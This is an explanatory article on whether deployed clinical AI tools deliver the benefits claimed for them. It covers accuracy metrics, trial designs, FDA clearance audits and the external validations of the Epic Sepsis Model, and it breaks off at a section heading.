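# How well deployed clinical AI systems deliver the benefits claimed for them

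## What do clinical AI systems promise, and how is a benefit shown?

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from medical data, such as past records, scans, heart tracings and notes, and gives doctors and nurses a prediction, a reading of an image or draft text to use in a patient's care. Hospitals have used computerised decision support for decades, but the older programs applied rules that people wrote, such as a rule to warn about two drugs that interact badly. Clinical AI has spread fastest in medical imaging. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025) reported that about 90% of US health systems had adopted some type of AI for imaging by 2025. The US Food and Drug Administration had by then cleared more than 1,200 clinical AI tools.

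Four kinds of system recur in the research. A *risk score* estimates how likely a patient is to become seriously ill and raises an alert when the estimate passes a set level. For example, the Epic Sepsis Model rescores hospital patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). An *image reader* analyses a scan or photograph, such as a picture of the retina that may show damage from diabetes. With *language-model decision support*, a doctor types in a patient's history and test results, and a large language model (the technology behind ChatGPT) proposes diagnoses or comments on a treatment plan. A *scribe* records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then corrects and signs.

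The benefits claimed for these systems are greater accuracy, earlier treatment, less work for staff, better health for patients and lower cost. The emphasis varies by product. For scribes, the main claim is that they save time, and *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* cites a reduction of up to 70% in administrative work for tools based on language models. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro's *AI Scribes* (2026) concludes that clinicians adopted scribes well ahead of robust evidence on safety and efficacy. Claims about cost are often based on calculations. Of the 20 studies in the review *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (2026), five reported costs, all of them projections rather than measured savings.

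Each claim made for a sepsis alert depends on the one before it. The alert's score is supposed to pick out the right patients, so that nurses and doctors treat them sooner, fewer die, and the hospital spends less on intensive care. Any of these steps can fail, and a study of one step is weak evidence about the next.

### Measuring accuracy

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 hospital patients, 30 (3%) have a condition or will soon develop it. That 3% is the *prevalence*. An alert system has a *sensitivity* of 60%, which means it flags 60% of the patients with the condition. Its *specificity* is 90%, which means it raises no alert for 90% of the patients without the condition. These rates give the following counts.

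| | With the condition | Without the condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 97 | 115 |
| No alert | 12 | 873 | 885 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

A nurse who receives an alert does not know which column the patient belongs to. What the nurse needs is the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the condition or go on to develop it:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

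In this example, the share of alerts that are true is (0.60 × 0.03) / (0.60 × 0.03 + 0.10 × 0.97) = 0.018 / 0.115, or about 16%. Staff would get more than five false alerts for every true one, and 12 of the 30 ill patients would set off no alert. The figures are invented, but they are within the range that Wong and colleagues measured in US hospitals.

The PPV is low mostly because the condition is rare. If 10% of the patients had it, the same system would produce 60 true alerts and 90 false ones, and the PPV would rise to 40%. A PPV from a specialist hospital with very sick patients therefore does not apply to a community hospital. Overall accuracy, the share of all patients whom the system classifies correctly, is also a poor guide when a condition is rare. The invented system's accuracy is 89%, but a program that never raised an alert would reach 97%, because 97% of the patients don't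 have the condition.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the *threshold*, the score at which the alert fires. Lowering the threshold catches more ill patients but causes more false alarms. Researchers usually report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to describe a model without fixing a threshold. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

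AUROC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all of its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but a surgeon would then read even a tumour that is very likely to be malignant as almost certainly benign. *Calibration*, which AUROC does not measure, is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the event occurs. Among patients given a 20% risk, for example, about 20% should turn out to have the condition. In a test on 894 women, ADNEX had a high AUROC of 0.91, but 23% more of the women had cancer than its probabilities implied. That matters when a surgeon uses a cut-off of 10% to choose between a limited and an extensive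 operation, because a woman whose true risk is 11% might get an estimate of 9%.

Choosing a cut-off is a medical judgement about harm. Van Calster and colleagues explain that a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each cancer properly treated. Clinicians from several countries consider thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable for ADNEX. For the same reason, there is no AUROC above which a model counts as useful. Five false alerts for each true one may be acceptable if the response is a quick look at the patient, but they are harder to justify if each alert leads to antibiotics and blood tests on a ward where the nurses are already overworked.

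### Accurate, acted on, and good for patients

Vendors and hospitals often conflate three claims that each need different evidence: that a system is accurate, that it changes care, and that patients do better.

An accurate AI system can still leave care unchanged. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (2026) describes a skin-lesion app in Swedish clinics that reached an AUROC of 0.960 for melanoma. Every lesion still went through the usual work-up, so the study could not isolate any effect on what the doctors did. The same review covers a randomised trial of a program that searched health records for signs of dementia. Used on its own, the program did not increase new diagnoses (10.3% of patients, against 12.4% under usual care, a difference that could be due to chance). New diagnoses rose only where clinics paired the program with a patient questionnaire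 (15.4%). *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide for clinicians, recommends asking first which decision the tool changes.

Evidence that care changed is usually a *process measure*, a measure of what clinicians do, such as how long they take to give antibiotics. A *patient outcome* is what happens to the patient, such as death, complications or recovery. A *surrogate measure* is a result that researchers use in place of a patient outcome because they expect it to predict one. For example, the number of polyps found during a bowel examination is a surrogate for cancers prevented. Process and surrogate measures are popular because they are quick to obtain. By contrast, counting the cancers that appear between breast screening rounds can take years, according to *Common performance metrics in AI*.

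A 2025 trial from Taiwan, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026), had results on all three claims. A program read the electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) of 13,631 hospital patients and, for about half of them, alerted the doctor if the heart was probably pumping weakly. Its sensitivity was 72% and its specificity 89%. Doctors called in a cardiologist for 29% of high-risk patients in the alert group and 24% in the other group. Of all patients, 1.5% in the alert group were newly diagnosed with a weak heart, compared with 1.1% in the other. Deaths within 30 days were practically the same, at 4.3% and 4.5%, but a heart diagnosis may take longer than a month to save lives, so this result does not rule out a later benefit. Taj and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias, chiefly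 because its published main outcome differed from the registered one.

Most published evidence goes no further than accuracy. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, used a scale from 1991 to classify papers on 173 imaging products sold in Europe. The lower levels are technical soundness and the software's stand-alone accuracy. The higher levels are better diagnoses by the radiologist, changed treatment, better patient outcomes and, at the top, value for society's money. Of the 421 papers added in the update, 57% measured stand-alone accuracy and about 24% reached any of the higher levels. The survey ended in March 2023, before the large breast-screening trials appeared. Newer reviews outside breast screening often show no improvement. None of the 20 studies reviewed in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* measured a patient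 outcome, although several had enrolled thousands of people in working clinics.

Workload is a partial exception to this ordering. Saving a doctor an hour of typing is a benefit even if patients' outcomes stay the same, but someone still has to measure the time saved and check that patients do no worse.

### What each study design can show

In a *retrospective test*, researchers run a model on stored records of patients whose treatment is already over. This is the cheapest design and the source of most published AUROCs. It can show that the data contain a usable signal, but not what a doctor would have done with the output, because no doctor saw it. Testing a model on patients from the same source as its training data tends to overstate its accuracy. A stricter test is *external validation*, which uses patients from places or periods that did not supply the training data. A hospital can also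 run the model on current patients while hiding the scores from staff. This tests the live data feed, but it is still a test of accuracy.

A *before-and-after study* compares a hospital's results before and after it switched the system on. Suppose deaths among sepsis patients fall from 20% to 17% in the year after an alert goes live. The alert may have saved lives, but the hospital may also have hired more nurses that year, or sepsis care may have been improving everywhere. If the hospital bought the alert after an unusually bad year, some recovery was likely anyway, an effect called regression to the mean. *Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data* lists this effect and background trends as the standard weaknesses of the design. An alert can also lower the death rate among diagnosed patients without saving any lives, if it prompts doctors to test more people and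 they find milder cases.

Researchers can strengthen the design by measuring repeatedly before and after the switch and adding a comparison group that never got the system, as Portela, Pronovost and colleagues (2015) advise in *How to study improvement interventions*. A weaker variant compares patients whose alert a clinician confirmed promptly with patients whose alert went unanswered. Prompt confirmation may only reflect a clear-cut illness or a well-staffed ward. Taj and colleagues ranked this design as offering the least protection against such confounding among the three non-randomised designs they examined.

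Randomisation deals with the problem by letting chance decide who gets the system, so that the groups otherwise differ only by luck. But randomising individual patients is awkward for many AI tools, because a doctor who has learned from the alerts may start to treat patients without alerts differently too. A *cluster-randomised trial* instead randomly assigns whole hospitals, wards or care teams to one group or the other. Patients in one hospital resemble each other, so a thousand patients from two hospitals provide less information than a thousand from fifty, and an analysis that ignores this will overstate its certainty. Lee, Middleton and Mahar (2024) make this point in *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine*, and add that a shortage of willing hospitals often limits such trials.

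A *stepped-wedge trial* is a cluster trial in which every hospital starts without the system and eventually gets it. At regular intervals, another hospital or group of hospitals switches it on, in random order, until all of them have it. Each hospital serves as its own comparison, and managers who have already decided to buy the system can still learn whether it works. But because the months without the system come before the months with it, a mild winter or a new treatment guideline towards the end of the trial can look like an effect of the system unless the analysis adjusts for time. Lee and colleagues warn that strong trends over time make the result hard to interpret.

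Angus and colleagues think that cluster and stepped-wedge designs will often suit AI tools better than the classic drug trial, though few tools have been through a randomised trial of any kind. They also stress that such a trial tests the software together with its screen layout, the staff's training and the wards' routines, and that some tools change during the study. A trial result therefore applies to one version of a system in one kind of setting.

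### Better, or no worse?

Trials also differ in what they are designed to show. A *superiority trial* tests whether the new method is better than the old one. A *non-inferiority trial* tests whether it is at least nearly as good, which makes sense when the new method's appeal is that it saves work or money.

Suppose that two radiologists reading every mammogram find 6 cancers per 1,000 women, and that a trial replaces one of them with an AI image reader. Before the trial starts, the investigators decide that missing up to 0.5 more cancers per 1,000 would be tolerable given the labour saved. This limit is the *non-inferiority margin*. Afterwards they look at the confidence interval, the range of true differences that fits the data reasonably well. If it runs from 0.3 fewer cancers found to 0.4 more, even the largest loss in the interval is smaller than the margin, so the image reader is non-inferior.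 If it runs from 0.2 more to 1.1 more, the image reader is superior. If it runs from 0.9 fewer to 0.8 more, the trial is inconclusive because the interval includes losses larger than the margin as well as gains.

Reports sometimes present that last result as "no significant difference". This does not prove that the two methods are equal, because a small enough trial will fail to find a difference between almost any two things, but readers easily take it as proof. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, describes further problems with non-inferiority trials. Careless conduct makes a superiority trial more likely to fail, but it can help a non-inferiority trial succeed, because badly delivered care blurs the difference between the groups. If a second system proves non-inferior to the first, and a third to the second,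 the third may still be unacceptably worse than the original method. The margin is also a judgement, and a generous margin makes non-inferiority easy to show. In the mammogram example, a non-inferior result would show only that the system does not miss many more cancers. Researchers would still have to count the radiologists' hours to show that it saved any.

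## What does regulatory clearance show about a device's benefit?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device in the United States. For most AI devices, the company has to show that the new product is about as safe and effective as one already on the market, much as in a non-inferiority test. The company usually doesn't have to show that patients do better when their doctors use the product.

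### Routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by how much control they need (*The 510(k) Program*, 2014). Class I devices need only the rules that apply to every device, such as good manufacturing practice. Class II devices also need special controls, such as performance standards. Class III is for devices that these controls cannot make reasonably safe and effective, typically because the devices sustain life or could cause serious injury.

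Class III devices typically need *premarket approval*, the strictest route, for which the company must supply clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. *De Novo* classification is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Because there is no similar device for comparison, the company must show that the device itself is safe and effective. Later products can then use it as their comparison. *510(k) clearance* allows a company to sell a device because it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the *predicate*. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. Of these, 877 came through 510(k), 22 through De Novo and two through premarket approval.

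Suppose a company has built a program that marks suspicious spots on chest X-rays. It first looks for a predicate, perhaps an older program with the same purpose. It then writes a submission. Submissions average about 35 pages, according to the FDA's *Content of a 510(k)*. The company states which patients and settings the program is for, describes how the program works, includes the proposed labelling and compares the program with the predicate feature by feature. Where the technology differs, the company must show that the difference does not make the program less safe or effective.

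The company must file at least 90 days before it starts selling. FDA staff check that the submission is complete and then review it. If they find the two products substantially equivalent, they issue a clearance order, put the program in the same class as its predicate and later post a summary online. Otherwise, the program falls into Class III, and the company needs premarket approval or a new classification.

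The FDA states that most devices cleared this way need no clinical data. For AI devices, companies often supply some anyway, usually from stored records. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 68.6% of the orthopaedic devices were supported by a retrospective clinical analysis and 8.6% by a formal trial. For the other 22.8%, companies reported no clinical testing and relied on the device's similarity to its predicate.

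### Software that needs no clearance

Some clinical AI never goes through any of these routes. A law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, took certain decision-support software out of the definition of a medical device. The current interpretation is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January. Software escapes device regulation if it meets all four of these conditions:

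1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, diagnoses and single test results.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

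Software that reads medical images fails the first condition. Whether a risk score meets the conditions depends largely on urgency, because a nurse with minutes to act cannot review the reasoning behind an alert. The guidance also contains a category between exempt and regulated. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate, provided it meets the other conditions.

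| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Risk of future heart attacks and similar events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same prediction for the next 24 hours |
| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death in hospital, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |
| A likely diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, for a doctor to review | A definitive diagnosis from images or heart tracings |

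Many of the slower risk scores built into health records can therefore operate without clearance. In its guidance, the FDA treats software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as a device that needs clearance, along with software that warns of deterioration from hourly pulse and oxygen readings. But the guidance is not binding, and the FDA may not have reviewed an alert that came with a hospital's records system.

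Whether scribes need clearance is less clear. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington interprets the FDA as treating documentation aids as administrative support, but considers their full status unsettled. Another law firm, Frier Levitt, notes that the guidance does not directly address documentation assistants or medical chatbots. Most scribes probably need no clearance if they only draft notes. A scribe that also proposed a diagnosis would have to meet the four conditions, and the fourth could be hard for a large language model to meet. The FDA recommends that developers describe the data behind a recommendation and the results of validation studies, and that the software flag missing inputs.

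The exemption therefore depends on clinicians checking the output. The FDA warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a system's advice when one's own judgement would have been better, and says it increases under time pressure.

### What the audits found

Several teams have searched the public record for the evidence behind authorised devices. Exempt software does not appear in their counts at all.

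Of the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues examined, 505 (56%) had a clinical performance study. Companies stated that they had done no such study for 218 devices, and the documents did not show whether there was one for the other 180. Buyers could learn little about the studies that were done. The public documents gave no design for 259 of the 505. Of the rest, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective without randomisation, and 12 were randomised. Sensitivity was available for 183 devices and the AUROC for 82. Fewer than a third of the studies had separate information for men and women.

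An audit of the 691 AI devices that the FDA cleared between September 1995 and July 2023 found similar gaps. The summaries for 95.5% of the devices gave no demographic information about the people in the tests, so a hospital cannot compare those people with its own patients. Six devices had data from randomised trials, and three reported patient outcomes, which in this audit included vital signs as well as survival.

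The same audit found 489 adverse event reports involving 36 of the devices. They described 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. That is a small number for 691 products, but such reports are a poor way to detect the harm diagnostic software is most likely to do. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour because the software didn't mark it may never learn of the mistake, let alone trace it to the software.

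The largest and most recent count is *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), which covered every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. It linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial. Twelve of the 34 had posted results and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three trials, for 0.2% of all devices, had a patient outcome such as death or serious illness as the main outcome. In 28 trials the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate measure, and in three it was a process measure. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and three of the 34 trials.

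### Did the registry search miss trials?

Abulibdeh and colleagues almost certainly missed some relevant studies. They took trial registration numbers from the summaries that accompany 510(k) clearances and ran automated searches of PubMed, the main index of medical papers, for device and company names together with words such as "mortality". But a 510(k) summary dates from the time of clearance, so it cannot include a trial that began two years later. The automated search would also miss a paper if a university team described the software in its abstract without naming the product.

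The team counted only trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, and this shaped the results. Companies ran 32 of the 34 trials, and none took place solely in one country outside the United States, although the paper's references include MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of AI in breast screening. The team acknowledges that it could not open every summary and did not look systematically for unregistered studies. It also classified each trial by its main outcome alone, so a trial that recorded deaths as a secondary outcome would not count among the three.

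Medical Xpress (2024) reported on another audit, which looked for published clinical validation of 521 AI devices and found far more prospective testing than the registry search did.

| Devices audited | Evidence searched | Devices with a prospective study | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 521 | Published validation data | 148 | 28% |
| 691 | FDA summaries | 53 | 8% |
| 903 | FDA website and summaries | 53 | 6% |
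| 1,357 | Linked trial registrations | 30 | 2% |

The last row has 30, not 34, because the paper's own table classes four of its trials as retrospective. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the definitions differ and a larger share of the devices in the later audits are new and have had little time to build up evidence. Still, the share depends heavily on where the auditors looked, so 2.5% and the figure of three devices tested on patient outcomes are both best read as minimums. A better search would be unlikely to reverse the general finding, since even in the most generous audit, more than two-thirds of the devices had no prospective validation, and 226 of the 521 had no published clinical validation.

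Some of the paper's percentages are also based on very few trials. For example, the third of radiology trials that excluded pregnant women was one trial out of three.

None of these audits measured whether the devices work. A device without a trial may save lives, do nothing or cause harm. Some evidence is also missing from trial registries for ordinary reasons. The FDA's *Examples of Real-World Evidence Used in Medical Device Regulatory Decisions* (2026) lists authorisations that drew on routinely collected data, including the clearance of a machine-learning program that predicts unstable circulation from medical records. One of the registry study's authors told the radiology news site AuntMinnie (*Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*) that clearance is "the beginning of due diligence, not the end". His team added that the FDA receives safety information that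 clinicians cannot read.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

A device sold in the European Union needs a CE mark. To get one, the manufacturer must prepare a clinical evaluation of the evidence on safety, performance and benefit. For most decision-support software, an independent certification body also assesses the manufacturer's documentation before sale. The evaluation can draw on published literature and retrospective tests, so a CE mark doesn't mean the device was tested in a randomised trial. Great Britain has its own device regulations but still accepts most CE-marked products.

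European evidence is harder to audit because, as Windecker and colleagues note, Europe has no dedicated public list of AI devices with a CE mark. Antonissen and colleagues' survey of imaging products sold there, described earlier, suggests a similar shortage of evidence on anything beyond accuracy.

### Should regulators ask for more before sale?

Regulators have reasons to ask for little evidence of benefit. Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, defends comparison with a predicate as the right test for most medical devices, and about 98% of those that need review before sale take that route. Many AI tools also carry little risk. If a program mismeasures the angle of a joint on an X-ray, a surgeon looking at the same image can correct it. Trials are slow, too, and Abulibdeh and colleagues concede that the tested version may be obsolete by the time a trial ends. Their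 audit had no comparison group of devices without AI, so it can't show that AI is a special case.

A trial before sale would show less about the benefit of an AI system than about that of a drug, because the result depends on the hospital's staff and routines as well as on the software.

Critics reply that if the predicate never had a clinical test, equivalence to it is little evidence of how a new device affects patients, and a third device can then rely on the second. Chains of non-inferiority trials have a similar weakness, but here the first device may never have been tested in a trial. The argument that clinicians review the output holds only if they notice the errors. Companies may also never produce evidence that isn't required before sale. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors reward clearance and insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown a benefit,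 so companies have little reason to run an expensive trial that could produce an unfavorable result.

Recall data give this side limited support. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 2.6% of devices with a clinical study had been recalled, compared with 7.8% of those without, but the adjusted estimates were very uncertain.

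Abulibdeh and colleagues propose spreading the testing over three stages. Before clearance, a company would test its device on stored data from varied populations and report their demographics. Around the time of clearance, it would run a prospective study of at least 500 patients in working clinics. After clearance, a trial at several centres would measure patient outcomes in at least 2,000 patients. This partly answers the objection about delay, because the largest trial would not delay the device's sale.

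The sample sizes need more thought, however. The team justifies the 500 partly by noting that most current trials fall short of it, but that doesn't show how many patients a study needs. Even 2,000 patients would often be too few to detect a difference in deaths. Suppose that 4% of patients die under usual care. With 1,000 patients in each group, a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to about 1.9%, but few alerts could plausibly halve deaths. A single sample size for all devices would be too large for the joint-measuring program and too small for a sepsis alert.

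US policy is moving towards lighter requirements. Under its 2022 decision-support guidance, the FDA generally expected exempt software to offer several options, and critics said such conditions held back innovation. The agency relaxed that condition in January 2026. The next day, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, it withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Hospitals therefore have to do more themselves to find out whether the products they buy help patients. In the interview with AuntMinnie, the registry study's co-author Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez suggested that hospitals ask vendors for the trial's registration number and main outcome, and ask how closely the people in the validation study resemble their own patients and who was excluded.

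## What went wrong with the Epic Sepsis Model, and did its replacement fix it?

Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the Epic Sepsis Model when researchers at the University of Michigan reported in 2021 that it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. Its developer, Epic Systems, released a second version the next year. In a comparison at four health systems, version 2 ranked patients by risk better than version 1 at all four. But most of its alerts are still false, and its measured accuracy can be good or poor depending on whether researchers score it once per patient or once per prediction.

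### Why hospitals want a warning

Sepsis occurs when the body's reaction to an infection, such as pneumonia, an infected wound or a urinary infection, gets out of control and damages the body's own organs. *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022) reports that more than 1.7 million Americans develop sepsis each year, and that at least 350,000 of the adults among them die in hospital or are discharged to a hospice. The main treatments are antibiotics and intravenous fluids, which seem to work better the sooner they start. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which each hour of delay was associated with a 4% increase in deaths. Because this is an association, hospitals can't use it to work out how many lives an earlier alert would save.

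Doctors often recognise sepsis late because its early signs, such as fever, a fast pulse and confusion, have many other causes. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, the intensive-care doctor Tom Valley says it can be hard to tell which infected patients can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care. US hospitals also have a reason to look for sepsis early because the government judges them on how they treat it.

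Researchers who test a sepsis alert need a rule for deciding from the records who had sepsis and when it began. The most common rule in research is Sepsis-3, published in 2016. It requires signs that clinicians suspected an infection, which means that they took a culture (a sample of blood or other fluid in which a laboratory tries to grow bacteria) and gave antibiotics. At about the same time, the patient's organ function must also worsen by at least two points on a scale that grades the lungs, kidneys and other organs. The rule behind the US quality measure instead combines signs of inflammation with organ damage. In the same 198,494 hospital visits, Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 cases of sepsis under Sepsis-3 and 2,366 under a version of the quality-measure rule.

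### How version 1 worked

Version 1, released in 2018, is a *penalised logistic regression*. The software multiplies each relevant item in a patient's record by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. Epic found the weights by fitting the model to past patients, with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero unless the data strongly support them. This makes the model rely less on chance patterns. The inputs include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and data on medicines, such as antibiotic orders.

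Epic developed and tested the model on 405,000 encounters (visits or hospital stays) from three health systems. Epic suggested that hospitals set the alert threshold between 5 and 8.

Training such a model also requires a *label*, the recorded event that the model should predict. Epic used billing codes for sepsis. In Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, criticised these codes as an unreliable guide to who had sepsis, because departments and hospitals bill differently. He also objected that Epic dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Epic had therefore trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed would probably have had no sepsis code, and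 so would have counted in training as not having sepsis.

### The Michigan test of 2021

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They defined sepsis by a combination of US public-health criteria and diagnostic codes backed by clinical signs, and calculated the AUROC from scores produced before its onset. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of the hospitalisations.

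The AUROC was 0.63. Epic's own information sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, the model produced these results:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. So many false alerts can lead to *alert fatigue*, in which staff ignore warnings because many earlier ones were false or unhelpful.

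Many of the 843 correct alerts would also have been of little use, because clinicians were already treating the patient. Wong, Otles and colleagues found 183 patients with sepsis who had set off an alert and had not received antibiotics promptly. They made up 7% of all sepsis cases and about one in every 38 patients with an alert.

### Epic's reply

Epic rejected the findings. In Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company called the researchers' set-up hypothetical because it left out the tuning hospitals should do before switching the model on. It also argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold. Epic said a threshold of 6 might suit a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, but ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one.

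This argument is weak. A threshold of six was within Epic's recommended range, and a committee at the Michigan hospital had chosen it for real alerts. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but increased the share of cases missed above 67%, a trade-off Epic acknowledged in the same statement. The threshold also cannot explain an AUROC of 0.63, which summarises performance across all thresholds. Dutta and colleagues describe version 1's weights as fixed, so a hospital could apparently change when the alert fired but not how the model ranked patients.

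Epic also told TechTarget, in *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, that the model was meant to find patients who were hard to recognise, and that it would probably have found the 183 whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The number is correct, but the model also produced thousands of false alerts, and an alert helps only if someone acts on it. The company added that the model had identified patients up to four hours before clinicians did, which is the best case and doesn't show the typical lead time. Epic described the model as completely transparent to customers, who could see the formula, the inputs and accuracy figures, but researchers and patients outside those hospitals couldn't see them.

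Epic had a better case on definitions. Sepsis has no single accepted definition, as the company told Becker's Hospital Review in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), and Sepsis-3 did not exist when Epic developed version 1. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. But the choice of definition matters when a model is meant to give early warning. If sepsis is defined as starting when a doctor orders antibiotics, a test can easily count an alert as a success even though the doctor had already suspected sepsis.

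### How a doctor's orders can raise the score

Suppose that at 2:00 pm a doctor suspects sepsis in a feverish patient and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. At 2:15 the model recalculates the patient's risk, using the antibiotic order as one of its inputs, and the score passes the threshold. At 2:45 a blood test shows that the kidneys are failing, and the patient now meets the definition of sepsis. A researcher who counts every score before 2:45 will record a correct prediction made half an hour ahead, even though the doctor learned nothing from it.

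This is a form of *label leakage*, in which the inputs contain traces of the answer. It can produce an excellent AUROC on stored records, because patients whom doctors suspect of having sepsis very often have it.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much version 1 depended on such signals. They used 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. For each hospitalisation they took the patient's highest score, but they changed the point at which they stopped counting. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. (Lactate in the blood rises when tissues are short of oxygen, and doctors often measure it when they suspect sepsis.)

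| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first order for tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The Epic Sepsis Model can look excellent, mediocre or useless on the same patients, depending on which of its scores a test counts. In 85% of sepsis cases, a doctor had placed at least one order suggesting they suspected sepsis before the patient met the definition. A test that counts all scores up to that point therefore includes many from after a doctor became suspicious. With those scores removed, version 1 ranked patients no better than chance. Only 5% of patients with an alert developed sepsis, about the same as the share of all patients who did, so an alert did not indicate a higher risk.

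Leakage explains only part of the drop, however, because the record also contains less information of every kind early in a stay. When the first of these orders appeared, the record of a typical patient with sepsis contained 22 laboratory and medication orders, compared with 79 by the time the patient met the definition. To separate the two causes, the team built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographic details and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. About 0.09 of Epic's 0.15 drop might therefore have happened without leakage, because predicting sepsis earlier is harder.

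The earliest cut-off is also strict. A lactate test was the first order in almost half of the cases, and doctors order it for other reasons too. An alert that arrived after the lactate test but before the antibiotics could still save time. When Kamran and colleagues moved the cut-off to the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was 0.55, still close to guessing.

The timing of alerts was no better in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments there during 2023, using the Sepsis-3 definition. Half of the patients who had both sepsis and an alert got the alert after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The positive predictive value for sepsis within the next six hours was 7.6%.

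The team put sensitivity over those six hours at 14.7%, but that figure is generous because it excludes 1,703 patients with sepsis for whom an alert had fired at some other time. Of all 5,433 patients with sepsis, only 550, or 10%, developed it within six hours after an alert. However, doctors could see the alerts and may have ordered cultures and antibiotics because of them, which would affect both the score and the recorded time of onset.

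### What Epic changed

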